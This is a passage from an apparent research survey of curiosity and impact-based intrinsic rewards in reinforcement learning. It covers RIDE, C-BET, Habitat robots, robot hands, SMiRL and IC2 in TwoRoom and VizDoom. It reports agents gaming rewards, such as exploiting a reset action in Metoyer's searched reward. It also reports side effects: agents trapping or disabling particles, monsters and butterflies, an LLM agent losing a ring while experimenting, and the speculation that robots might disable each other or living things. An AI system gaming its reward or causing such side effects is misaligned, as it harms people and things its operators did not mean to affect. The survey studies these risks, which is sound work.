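That explanation fits a television that flickers by itself better than it fits this ball. The agent influences the ball's colour, and a switch is good evidence of which action it took, so there is reason for the features to include the colour. *CIG* makes a similar point about ICM, whose features filter out noise unrelated to the agent's actions but not noise that an action triggers. RIDE's divisor probably helps as well, because MiniGrid has only six colours, and an agent that stands still and keeps switching soon returns to combinations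 it has already seen in that episode.

Parisi and colleagues used the same puzzle to see how the ball changed an agent's habits. They made "drop" the action that switched the colour, and compared C-BET with a count-based agent whose counts they also reset at random. The table shows the share of each agent's actions that were drops and toggles, and the agent's average success rate in ten other puzzles.

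| Agent | Ball in training? | Drop | Toggle | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-BET | no | 6.0% | 26.1% | 11.4% |
| C-BET | yes | 12.8% | 24.7% | 9.8% |
| Count-based | no | 5.6% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Count-based | yes | 22.2% | 6.8% | 17.9% |

Both agents used "drop" more when it switched the ball's colour, and the count-based agent did so almost four times as often. Yet its success elsewhere nearly doubled, which Parisi and colleagues attribute to less toggling. Without the ball, unlocked doors were the only objects in these mazes that changed, and both agents spent more than a quarter of their actions on toggling. With the ball, the count-based agent toggled less and moved forward more, so it reached more places.

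### How the camera decides what counts as a change

RIDE and C-BET both reward changes in whatever the designer chooses to measure. Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the number 5 stands for a key and 10 for the agent. If empty tiles are 0, a step by the agent lowers one tile by 10 and raises another by 10, so the distance between the two observations is √(10² + 10²), or about 14. Picking up the key lowers one tile by 5, so the distance is 5. An agent rewarded by this distance will prefer walking to picking up the key. If the designer had used 50 for the key, the agent would prefer picking it up, even though the world would be the same.

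MiniGrid normally shows the agent what is in front of it, so the view changes whenever the agent turns. C-BET computes changes from a panorama that joins four views, facing north, east, south and west. This panorama stays the same when the agent turns but still changes when the agent takes a step.

Parisi and colleagues tested both cameras with a reward based only on how rare a change was, not on how often the agent had visited a state. The table shows how the trained agents divided their actions, with C-BET for comparison. The small remainder in each row is the "done" action.

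| Reward | Turning | Moving forward | Picking up, dropping or toggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare changes, forward view | 69.9% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
| Rare changes, panorama | 21.3% | 58.4% | 20.1% |
| C-BET | 21.8% | 51.5% | 23.8% |

The agent spent most of its time turning on the spot when it had the forward view. With the panorama, it turned far less and handled objects four times as often. The formula and the puzzles were the same, so the change in view alone caused this shift from looking around to altering things.

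Neither version explored well on its own. The agent with the panorama reached the test puzzles' goals 18% of the time on average, compared with 28% for an agent that counted only states and 34% for C-BET. C-BET counts states from the forward view and changes from the panorama, and Parisi and colleagues attribute most of its advantage to this combination.

### "Impact" where nothing moves

The same rewards can also work in places where the agent cannot alter anything. Parisi and colleagues tested C-BET in Habitat, a simulator that lets an agent move through realistic scans of homes and offices. The agent's only actions were moving forward 25 centimetres and turning 10 degrees, so every "change" that C-BET counted was a change in the agent's own position and view. With C-BET, the agent covered about twice as much of an apartment as it did with the other rewards, and it also covered more of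 seven scenes it had not seen before.

Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2021), in *Focus on Impact*, adapted RIDE to a robot that maps the inside of buildings. They describe their reward as encouraging actions that have an impact on the environment, but this robot, too, can only move forward or turn. They measure impact as the distance between the features of two successive camera images. A camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so they replace the visit count with one of two estimates. One counts visits to each square of a grid on the floor, and the other is a pseudo-count based on how predictable the image has become.

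Bigazzi and colleagues tested the robot in simulated buildings that it had not seen in training. After 1,000 steps in the largest ones, the robot had seen 212 square metres on average with the pseudo-count version and 185 with a prediction-error reward. When they kept the pseudo-count but removed the distance between images, the area fell to 172. Removing the distance made little difference with the floor squares, where the robot saw 190 square metres with it and 195 without it. The distance between images can therefore help a robot explore, but how much depends on the method of counting.

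In their setting, the robot is rewarded for observation-seeking novelty, although neither they nor Parisi and colleagues use the term. The furniture stays where it was, and the robot receives reward for seeing more of it. Bigazzi's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Embodied Agents*, describes impact as a significant change in the agent's knowledge or its internal representation of the environment. This is very different from "impact" in an impact penalty, which is meant to penalize effects on the world. An impact penalty computed from the same camera features would penalize the robot for looking around.

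The robot is harmless because its actions are limited, not because of its reward. Bigazzi and colleagues note that the version with floor squares works only when the robot's location can stand for the state, while the version with pseudo-counts could also suit tasks in which the agent alters its environment. With an arm, the same robot could earn the reward by rearranging the room. Even without one, a real robot can bump into things, so the researchers blocked the simulated robot whenever it touched an obstacle to keep it from learning to slide along walls. The physical robot then explored without bumping into obstacles.

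### What the designers say about harm

Raileanu and Rocktäschel recognized that RIDE might attract an agent to large changes that nobody wants. They tested this in a puzzle with moving obstacles, where chasing the obstacles would earn a high curiosity reward. The agent learned to avoid them and reach the goal. But the designers had already penalized the harm in this puzzle: an agent that hits an obstacle loses 1 point and the episode ends. The test shows that a clear penalty can outweigh the attraction of change, but not how the agent would treat a fragile object that the task reward leaves out.

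In their conclusion, Raileanu and Rocktäschel call for algorithms that distinguish desirable from undesirable impact, so that agents act safely and avoid distractions. RIDE doesn't make this distinction, so unlocking a door and breaking it earn the same reward if they move the features by the same distance and lead to states the agent has visited equally often.

Parisi and colleagues raise a similar concern about C-BET. During its initial exploration, the agent may be curious about dangerous states or harmful objects that it should avoid. They add that exploring out of curiosity is unacceptable in many real situations, and give the example of a self-driving car running over pedestrians. They suggest gradually reducing the influence of the exploration policy when exploration conflicts with the task. This could limit the conflict later in training, but the agent would still do most of its exploring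 at the start, when it knows least about what is dangerous.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite RIDE as a standard example of a change-based reward. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as favouring transitions that are novel and caused by the agent's decisions. But several recent comparisons in MiniGrid leave out RIDE and C-BET, so they do not show how the two methods would rank today.

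These comparisons do confirm that representation matters. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) tested four rewards in MiniGrid, including a count-based reward and ICM. When the agent received the usual three numbers per tile, the count-based reward learned fastest in every puzzle. When it received colour images of the same tiles, the count-based reward did poorly in most puzzles, because its method of grouping similar images missed the features that mattered. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) likewise recommends designing the curiosity reward and the representation together.

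The ranking of rewards also depends on the puzzle. In *ARM-FM* (2025), ICM did better than RND and a disagreement reward in puzzles with a key and a door. With a disagreement reward, the agent trains several prediction models and is rewarded when their predictions differ. *CIG* used different puzzles and a different learning method, and got nearly the opposite result after adding random noise that depended on the agent's actions. The success rates of ICM, RND and E3B, a reward for observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode, fell to nearly zero. Only two methods, both based on disagreement, kept solving the puzzles, because the models' disagreement vanishes when an outcome is purely random.

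*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) is the closest recent successor to RIDE and C-BET because it rewards looking and altering separately. Metoyer used an automated search to choose how much an agent should earn for a new view, a pickup, a drop and a toggle. In the selected reward, the first new view of an episode earns about 0.14, the first pickup 0.16, the first drop 0.24 and the first toggle 0.10, so more than three quarters of the total for these first events is for changing something. The reward for new views slowly becomes available again, but repeated pickups, drops and toggles earn nothing, and the total per episode is capped at about 0.64.

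Metoyer tested this reward on a puzzle that the search had not used, in which the agent must find a key and unlock a door. The success rate averaged 46% over all of training, compared with 6% for a reward based on novelty within the episode and less than 1% for the task reward alone. Rewarding changes helped in a task that consists largely of making them. A reward that Metoyer had designed by hand did better, at 77%. In this puzzle, its rewards for handling objects covered only picking up a key and opening the locked door. This is close to the distinction that Raileanu and Rocktäschel asked for, except that a person had to specify which changes mattered.

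The searched reward also had a weakness that the search could not have revealed. In another key-and-door puzzle, Metoyer turned the useless "done" action into a reset that immediately gave the agent all the reward still available from the four events. Average success fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% achieved by agents with only the task reward. The agents had found a way to earn a curiosity reward without seeing anything new or changing anything on the grid.

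## Blocks and robot hands: prediction error as a reason to touch things

RIDE and C-BET reward change directly. A prediction-error reward can also lead an agent to rearrange a room, even though it has no term for change.

An agent's next view can differ from its prediction because the agent moved, because it pushed something, or because something else moved by itself. In a small room where nothing moves by itself, the agent soon sees every corner and learns how its own steps and turns change the view. After that, its worst predictions are about what happens when it pushes something.

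Psychologists study a similar situation with infants whose arm movements control a mobile. In a 2006 experiment by Watanabe and Taga, cited in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, four-month-olds moved the relevant limb more selectively than two-month-olds did. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) simulates an infant that repeatedly picks the limb movement it currently finds most interesting and predicts what the mobile will do.

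### A room with one object

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, tested whether prediction error alone could produce this kind of play. Their simulated room is 10 metres square, with a floor and walls that never change. It contains one or two blue objects from a set of 16 shapes, such as cubes, cones and balls. The agent sees through a forward-facing camera and has no arms. With one object present, it chooses eight numbers at each step. Two move and turn the agent, and six set the forces and twists it applies to the object. These six have an effect only in what the researchers call a "play state", when the object is in view and within two metres.

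The agent trains two networks at once, a world model and a self-model. In the main version, the world model infers the agent's action from the images before and after it. ICM's feature network does the same, but here the error in that inference is the curiosity signal. The self-model predicts how large the world model's errors will be over the next several steps if the agent takes a given action.

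To choose an action, the agent draws 1,000 candidates at random. For each candidate a, it adds up the errors the self-model predicts to get a score σ(a). It then picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(βσ(a)), where the constant β sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. As training reduces the world model's errors, the agent keeps looking for actions that produce larger ones.

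At first the agent mostly moves around and rarely touches the object. The world model's error falls as the model learns the effects of this movement. Then the error rises again, because the agent has started to seek out the object and push it. The table shows how much time different agents spent in a play state. Two of the versions used a world model whose image-processing layers were frozen at random values.

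| World model | Choice of actions | Time in a play state |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the action | Seeks error | 61.1% |
| Works out the action, frozen layers | Seeks error | 47.9% |
| Predicts features of the next view | Seeks error | 12.8% |
| Works out the action | Random | 0.4% |
| Works out the action, frozen layers | Random | 0.5% |

The main agent spent about 150 times as long with the object as the same agent acting at random. A companion paper, *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), reports a similar gap, with 59.0% for the curious agent and 0.4% or less for the random ones.

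A play state requires only that the object be within reach, whether or not it moves. But every candidate action includes random forces, so an agent in a play state nearly always pushes the object. Haber and colleagues did not separate observation-seeking from world-altering novelty, and the 61.1% includes some of each, since the agent also turns to keep the object in view.

With two objects in the room, an agent whose self-model looked 40 steps ahead gathered both and pushed them around together, which produced larger prediction errors than playing with one. Agents that looked only 5 or 20 steps ahead did not learn to do this. Looking further ahead therefore led the agent to rearrange the room more, although it was maximising the same signal.

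### What the agent learned, and what the designers built in

The agent learned from touching the object. On test examples with an object in reach, Haber and colleagues found that its world model identified the applied force correctly 51.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the agent that acted at random. Its visual features were also better for telling the 16 shapes apart, with 28.5% accuracy compared with 12.3%.

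But the agent with frozen layers spent almost half its time with the object and reached only 33.1% on the force test, less than an agent that had hardly touched anything. Its world model was poor, so its prediction errors stayed high and kept drawing it to the object. A prediction-error signal rewards touching whether or not the agent learns from it.

Some design choices also favoured objects. In the one-object room, the self-model predicted only whether the error would exceed a threshold. The researchers set the threshold above almost all the errors from the agent's own movement and below almost all those from handling objects. They describe it as tuned for object attention, and add that the exact value seems to matter little as long as it separates the two kinds of error.

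The prediction problem also made objects more rewarding. In the companion paper, the correct answer for the six force numbers is zero whenever no object is in reach, so the world model has only two numbers to infer, compared with eight once the agent approaches the object. The agent that predicted its next view had a lower figure, 12.8%, which suggests that the choice of prediction problem matters. The main version can even reward an action that changes nothing. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard the agent presses, so the world model can never infer the force from the images.

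Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, saw similar behaviour in agents with no curiosity reward. They gave language-model agents simulated bodies on an island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The prompt set no task but described the agent as curious and easily bored. Each observation listed the position, shape and colour of everything on the island, so the agents could learn little more by looking.

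Over 30 hours, the thirteen agents in the main experiment did things such as stacking cubes, climbing hills and laying out patterns. Several tested the island's physics. One agent threw the ring gently to see what would happen, then threw it harder and lost it in the sea. The ring came back because the simulator restored the island every hour. Without that reset, the agent would have lost the ring permanently just by experimenting with throwing it.

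### A robot hand that pays for force

The natural remedy is to charge the agent for rough handling. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a five-fingered robot hand and a single block, first in simulation and then with a real hand. They call the charge an "impact penalty", but here "impact" means a rise in force at the fingertips, not a lasting side effect. If f is the force that a sensor measures, the impact at time t is

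m = max(0, f(t+1) − f(t)).

The hand would receive almost no penalty for slowly pushing a vase towards the edge of a table, but a large one for a sharp tap that left the vase in place. The penalty also compares only two consecutive sensor readings, so it has no baseline for what would have happened if the hand had done nothing.

The penalty for one sensor is (1 − a(m))m, where a(m) is how acceptable an impact of m newtons is:

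a(m) = 1/(1 + exp(2(m − 2))).

| Rise in force in one step | Acceptability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 newton | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 newtons | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 newtons | 0.12 | 2.64 |
| 5 newtons | 0.002 | 4.99 |

In the first task, the agent earned 1 point for pressing the block with more than 5 newtons. Reaching 5 newtons in a single step incurs a penalty of 4.99 points, so the agent loses about 4 points overall. Reaching it in five steps of 1 newton incurs a total penalty of 0.60, so the agent gains about 0.4. An agent that never touches the block gets zero, so avoiding contact is its best option until it discovers the gentle press, which it can only do by touching the block.

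In training with the task reward alone, the agent quickly learned to press the block, but hit it hard. With the penalty added and no curiosity reward, it stopped touching anything and failed to learn the task.

### Curiosity about movement or about the penalty

Huang and colleagues tried two curiosity rewards as a counterweight. Both rewards equal −log p, where p is the probability density that a set of five networks assigned to the actual outcome. In dynamics-based surprise, the networks predict the hand's next state (its joint positions, joint speeds and touch readings). In penalty-based surprise, they predict only the penalty.

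The researchers simply added dynamics-based surprise to the penalty. They combined penalty-based surprise with it differently, because a plain sum could have made a violent blow worthwhile if the resulting penalty was hard enough to predict. If c is the size of the penalty and s is the surprise, the agent receives

b·s − (1 − b)·c,

where b is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. If b follows the same curve as the acceptability of an impact, a penalty of 1 with a surprise of 1 gives the agent +0.76. A penalty of 4 with the same surprise gives it −3.9. Curiosity therefore cancels most of the charge for a light touch and almost none of the charge for a hard blow. When there is no penalty, there is no curiosity reward either, so the agent cannot earn it by waving its fingers in the air.

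The simulated hand first explored with no task. With dynamics-based surprise and no penalty, the largest impact in a run was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. Adding the penalty reduced it to between 0 and 5 newtons with either kind of surprise. These figures exclude runs without any impact. The agent with dynamics-based surprise mostly tried unusual hand positions and didn't touch the block much, while the agent with penalty-based surprise touched it often and gently.

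This difference determined whether the penalized agent learned the pressing task. It failed with dynamics-based surprise, but with penalty-based surprise it learned as quickly as an agent with no penalty, and it pressed gently. Huang and colleagues show success as learning curves and do not state percentages.

In the next task, the block was fragile. An impact above 3 newtons broke it and subtracted 0.5 points, while a successful press added 5. The agent with only the task reward broke the block a few times and then avoided it. Penalty-based surprise again worked best, and it was the only version that learned both tasks well. It was also the most successful in tests with the real hand and a foam block. ICM did not solve either task consistently on the real hand, and its contact forces often exceeded 5 newtons.

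The penalty discouraged touching, which could have taught the agent to be gentle, while the curiosity reward encouraged it to touch again. Neither effect is good or bad in itself. The balance depends on how quickly b falls as the penalty grows, and the researchers note that a more tolerant setting makes the task easier to learn but raises the average force. A penalty for lasting side effects would apply to different actions, but it would create the same conflict wherever an agent can learn something only by doing what the penalty discourages.

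### Later robots have to be pointed at objects

Recent work supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that it matters what a robot is curious about, and it limits what the 2018 result implies for robots. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated gripper whose only reward was disagreement between several prediction models. The gripper learned to grasp and lift an object when the reward included disagreement about touch, but rarely engaged with the object when touch was left out.

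A gripper can find plenty of uncertain outcomes by moving through empty air, even if nothing around it moves. The agent of Haber and colleagues could only roll and turn, so it had fewer alternatives to pushing objects, and it could push anything in view from two metres away. In a still world, an agent is therefore likely to find surprise by moving objects, but the movements of a complicated body can be surprising enough to compete with that.

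Iten and colleagues also put four objects in front of the gripper. When it was curious about touch alone, it grasped mostly one object, but when it was curious about both touch and vision, it spread its grasps over about two. They warn that curiosity about contact does not keep forces safe or stop the robot from handling things it should leave alone. They did not test fragile objects.

Other designers also give touch extra weight. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) weights the curiosity reward at 1 for touch and 0.03 for vision, although the two signals may differ in scale. Robots without curiosity reached a success rate of 80.8%, but needed twice as much training as the most curious ones.

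*ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) replaces surprise with a count of how often each finger has touched each part of an object. The paper compares this reward with others on seven tasks for robot hands, adding each one to a task reward. The table shows average success rates.

| Added reward | After 40% of training | After all training |
|---|---|---|
| New contacts | 75% | 86% |
| None | 47% | 58% |
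| New distances between hand and object | 42% | 54% |
| Errors in predicting contact forces | 34% | 56% |

Prediction error did worst early on, which Liu and colleagues attribute to forces that jump unpredictably when a finger makes or loses contact. The hand earned reward for novel distances by approaching the object without touching it. Liu and colleagues also criticise Huang and colleagues' gentleness signal as too coarse, because it does not distinguish where on the object contact occurs.

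Their own reward keeps separate counts for different positions of the object. This keeps the agent from abandoning a contact that it needs again later. Over many episodes, an object in an unfamiliar position also yields more reward than one in a familiar position, so the agent has a reason to move the object. The reward does not penalize force or side effects. *PlayPolicy* (2026) instead trains robots on human play, arguing that curiosity rewards do not steer a robot towards safe contact with objects.

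### When the room is lively

An agent can find surprises without touching anything if the room keeps changing by itself. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, placed an agent in the middle of a room with other objects. One ball stayed still, one went back and forth, one moved at random, and one or two behaved like living things, for example by chasing each other. The agent could only turn, and it could see just one of these behaviours at a time.

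The agent did best when rewarded for learning progress, the difference between the errors of an older and a newer version of its world model. With this reward, it spent more time watching the lifelike movers and built a world model that was, on average, 7.8 times as accurate as that of an agent turning at random. When rewarded for prediction error, its model was only 0.6 times as accurate as the randomly turning agent's, because it was drawn to the random mover, much as earlier agents were drawn to the television.

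In most versions of this room, the agent received only observation-seeking novelty, because turning changed only its own view. In one version, however, a ball played peekaboo, hiding behind an object when the agent stared at it and coming out when the agent looked away. Looking changed the world in that version, even though the agent could not touch anything.

Kim and colleagues' agent could only watch. *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (Doyle, Shader and colleagues, 2023) gave a simulated infant two arms, two balls and a caregiver. If the infant pointed at the pink ball, the caregiver rolled it to the infant. If it pointed at the green ball, the caregiver threw that ball around the room for the infant to watch.

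The prediction-error agent started the rolling game in 64% of episodes and the throwing game in 2%. It spent most of the rolling game hitting the ball back and forth between its arms, where the ball's path remained hard to predict. The comparison somewhat favors the rolling game, because an infant acting at random started it in 9% of episodes and the throwing game in almost none. Still, the agent could have started the throwing game and had a lively scene to watch, but it mostly chose the game in which it could hit the ball.

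Doyle and colleagues then varied how often the caregiver responded, this time with a disagreement reward. When the caregiver almost never responded, the infant mainly explored the movements of its own body, although both balls were in the room. They note that the infant probably first saw a ball move because the caregiver had moved it. Without that help, the infant's own arms were the easiest thing for it to affect.

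## Two rooms with moving particles: watching them or stopping them

An agent in a room with moving objects can watch them, keep them moving, as the simulated infant did with its ball, or stop them. In *SMiRL* ("surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) gave an agent a reason to stop them by reversing the usual curiosity reward, so that the agent gets more reward the more familiar its situation is. They argue that in realistic settings, weather, other agents and accidents supply plenty of novelty anyway. A novelty-seeking agent can get its reward by watching, while a surprise-minimising agent has to act to keep things steady. In Tetris, where pieces pile up unless the player clears them, their agent learned to clear rows without any reward from the game.

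The method assumes that the agent sees the whole state. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that see only part of it. Its TwoRoom environment is a five-by-five grid with a wall down the middle. The left room is empty, and the right room holds two particles that move and bounce off the walls. The agent sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it. It can step in four directions, wait, or "tag" a particle in view, which stops the particle permanently. An episode lasts 100 steps, and the agent has no task.

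Rhinehart and colleagues wanted agents to gain control of their surroundings, so they count a stopped particle as a success. Under the do-nothing comparison, stopping a particle is also a lasting effect on the world, while watching one changes only the agent's own position.

### Three rewards that sound alike

In TwoRoom, avoiding surprises, finding out where the particles are and keeping the world settled lead to different behaviour, although all three can be described as "reducing uncertainty".

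The SMiRL reward is

r = log p(o),

where p(o) is the probability of the current view, judged by the views the agent has had so far in the episode. Rhinehart and colleagues applied it to what the agent sees, because the agent has no access to the full state.

Their other rewards need a model of the hidden state. They trained a network that turns the agent's past images and actions into a belief q(z), a probability distribution over the hidden states z that the world might be in now. The network also forecasts each state from the one before it and the agent's action. Information gain about the present state compares the two:

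r = E[KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | z′, a))].

Here z′ is the previous state, a is the action, and the expectation is over the previous states that the agent considers possible. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The agent therefore earns reward when an image gives it information about the state that was not in the forecast. The unknown here is where things are now, whereas for Houthooft and colleagues it was the laws by which things move.

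The third objective is low entropy of the states that the agent believes the world has visited. Let q̄(z) be the average of all the agent's beliefs in the episode so far. If the particles wander, q̄ spreads over many states. If they stay put and the agent knows where they are, q̄ concentrates on one. The most direct reward for this, which Rhinehart and colleagues call niche creation, is

r = E[log q̄(z)],

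with the expectation over the current belief q. Their main method, IC2 ("intrinsic control via information capture"), adds a term:

r = E[log q̄(z) − log q(z)] = −KL(q ‖ q̄).

The added term is the entropy of the current belief, so it favours a vaguer belief and is meant to encourage exploration. Finally, they tested a certainty reward, r = −H(q), which is high when the current belief is definite.

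### One particle in four cells

A smaller example shows how these rewards differ. Suppose a single particle jumps at every step to one of four equally likely cells, and the agent knows these probabilities. The agent can face a blank wall, watch all four cells, or stop the particle and keep watching it. The table gives the long-run reward per step, in bits.

| Reward | Face the wall | Watch | Stop the particle |
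|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL, on views | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Information gain about the state | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Certainty | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Information gain rewards the agent only for watching the particle. After each jump, the agent no longer knows where the particle is, and it gains information by looking again. Stopping the particle would end these rewards, so the agent has a reason to leave it alone. Under the SMiRL reward, looking at a blank wall is as good as stopping the particle, and usually easier.

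Watching a particle and stopping it earn the same certainty reward, but stopping earns more if a second particle is jumping somewhere the agent can't see at the same time. Watching the first particle then leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the second at every step. Looking back and forth doesn't help, because a particle's last position can't be used to predict its next one. If the agent stops both particles, it knows where they are for the rest of the episode, wherever it looks. Rhinehart and colleagues give this reason for tagging in TwoRoom, where the agent can rarely see both particles at once. Looking at a particle only shows the agent where it is now, so the agent loses reward whenever the particle later moves unpredictably out of view, until it tags the particle.

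Niche creation rewards the agent for stopping the particle even when the agent can watch everything. Suppose the particle cycled through the four cells in a fixed order. Once the agent knew the order, it would be certain of the particle's position without looking, so the certainty reward would give it no reason to interfere. But the particle would still visit four cells, so niche creation would penalise the agent 2 bits per step until it stopped the particle. Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate the difference with a goat that wanders out of view. An agent that seeks low entropy over time first finds the goat and then builds a fence around it.

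Because of the extra term in IC2, an agent earns as much reward by facing the wall as by stopping the particle. Its belief while facing the wall is vague but never changes, so q equals q̄ and the reward is 0. The IC2 formula therefore does not guarantee that an agent will stop anything, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### What the trained agents did

Rhinehart and colleagues trained three agents with each reward and tested each agent in 50 episodes. These are the averages for TwoRoom:

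| Reward | Particles stopped | Particles in view |
|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 66% |
| Niche creation | 50% | 46% |
| Certainty | 6% | 1% |
| Information gain about the state | 0% | 55% |
| SMiRL, on views | 25% | 27% |
| None (random actions) | 61% | 28% |

The SMiRL agent often hid in the empty room. The information-gain agent found the particles and watched them, while the IC2 agent found and stopped them. The grid is so small that the random agent stopped 61% of the particles just by trying every action. The information-gain agent had the particles in view about twice as often as the random agent but stopped none, so training must have taught it to avoid tagging them, as the four-cell example predicts.

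Two rewards did worse than expected from their formulas. The certainty agent should at least have watched the particles, but it almost never had one in view. The learned model may be the reason, since the agent's belief about a room it never enters can be definite and wrong. Niche creation, the only reward in the example that singles out stopping, stopped about half as many particles as IC2. For a similar gap in another environment, Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the extra term in IC2 made the agent explore more.

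If the model contained no particles, an agent would have no reason to leave the empty room. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a second policy with a disagreement reward, a form of ordinary curiosity, and used the experience it collected to improve the model.

They also tested the rewards in a larger TwoRoom, with five particles in a 15-by-15 grid, and in two three-dimensional environments. In one, a box bounces around a large room, and the agent can freeze it or trap it against a wall. The other is a VizDoom arena where monsters close in on an agent that can only turn and shoot.

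| Reward | Large TwoRoom: particles stopped | 3D room: time box captured | Arena: monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Information gain + niche creation | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Information gain about the state | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL, on views | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| None (random actions) | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |

The two agents differ most clearly in the arena. The information-gain agent turned until a monster was close, then swung the camera back and forth with the monster in the middle of the picture. Each image was informative because the monster's movements were hard to predict. The agent rarely hit a monster with a shot. The IC2 agent turned steadily in one direction and shot what it found. It killed as many monsters as an agent trained on the game's real score, which averaged 28.0.

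The other two environments give weaker evidence that an information-gain agent leaves objects alone. In the large TwoRoom, it stopped about as many particles as the random agent did, and it captured the box slightly more often. But it had the box in view 54% of the time, compared with 16% for the random agent, and an agent that stays close to a box to watch it may block its movement by accident. In Rhinehart and colleagues' plots of rewards over single episodes, freezing the box produced low information gain throughout, while the other rewards were high.

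Adding information gain to niche creation gave mixed behaviour. In the four-cell example, this sum is 0 for both watching and stopping, so it favours neither. The trained agents stopped 92% of the particles in the small TwoRoom, but they stared at the monsters without killing any. In the room with the box, they tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, so it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that this movement supplied extra information gain.

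They also describe how a reward for a settled world could do harm. Several robots in one place might learn to trap or disable each other, because each is a source of uncertainty to the others. An agent among living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more. In both cases, the agent would alter the world to prevent novelty rather than to seek it.

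### Butterflies in full view

The SMiRL agent in TwoRoom mostly left the particles alone because it could avoid seeing them. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested surprise minimisation in a grid where butterflies move at random and the agent can't hide from them because it sees the whole grid. The surprise-minimising agent caught the butterflies, since an emptier grid varies less. A surprise-maximising agent, with the opposite reward of −log p, avoided catching them. In a maze where nothing moved, the surprise-minimising agent stood still and the surprise-maximising agent explored.

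Minimising surprise can thus lead an agent to hide from moving things or to remove them, depending on whether it can change its view without changing the world. The size of the effect is uncertain. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, ran SMiRL on the same kind of grid, where it caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, only slightly more than a random walker's 2.29.

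Novelty-seeking agents did not reliably spare the butterflies either. An agent with the random network distillation reward caught 3.26 per episode, and Furutanpey and Dustdar's own agent caught 3.47. Their agent's novelty reward is based on counts kept separately for each number of butterflies still alive, so every catch puts it in situations with fresh counts. Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute most of its novelty reward to this effect, which is world-altering novelty in this report's terms.

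### Throwing a die to look at it again

The information-gain agent in TwoRoom could move its view or stop a particle, but it had no action that made a particle less predictable. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of an agent that can produce unpredictable outcomes by throwing a fair die.

Suppose the die lies on a table and the agent can see that it shows a four. Looking again earns nothing. The agent then throws the die without watching it land, and all six faces become equally likely. When it looks, it learns which face is up, and its information gain is

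H(Z | h) − H(Z | o, h) = ln 6 − 0 ≈ 1.79 nats.

Here h is the agent's history, o is the new observation and Z is the hidden state. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and 1.79 nats are about 2.58 bits. The agent can repeat the throw any number of times. After a hundred throws it has collected 179 nats, but it still knows only which face is up, as it did at the start.

The coin flips in the alarm environment produced no information gain, because the unknown there was the alarm's schedule. Here the unknown is the present state of the world, so every throw creates a new fact for the agent to find out.

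Belikov splits the uncertainty about the next observation into two parts:

H(O | h) = E[H(O | z, h)] + I(O; Z | h).

The first part is noise that would remain even if the agent knew the state. The second is the expected information gain, or how much the observation is expected to reveal about the state. Static in a camera belongs to the first part and earns no reward, while a die on a table belongs to the second. The picture on a television could belong to either, depending on whether the agent's model treats it as part of the world's state. If the agent sees the entire state, every random event in the world falls into the second part. Furutanpey and Dustdar note that information gain about the state is then the full entropy of the forecast, and they leave this term out of their reward. The term then equals the average surprise, −log p, so it too rewards the agent for seeking chance events.

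A simple account of the total shows when looking is enough. On average, over an episode,

total gain = uncertainty at the start + fresh uncertainty − uncertainty at the end.

In a world where nothing changes, the agent's total reward can never exceed its initial uncertainty, and it has no reason to disturb anything it can simply look at. The moving particles in TwoRoom kept creating new uncertainty, so the agent could keep earning reward by watching them. With the die, the agent can add ln 6 nats of uncertainty itself whenever it chooses to roll.

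Observation alone is therefore enough for an agent with this reward only if the agent cannot create new uncertainty or gets no reward for creating it. The facts must also be visible, unlike the words in the sealed letter.

Whether an agent can create uncertainty depends on the actions available to it, and few robots with an arm would be as limited as the agent in TwoRoom. Rhinehart and colleagues write that an information-gain agent "may cause chaotic events" whose outcomes it only partly understands. The agent would then gain more information than if it had stood still, but end up less certain than before.

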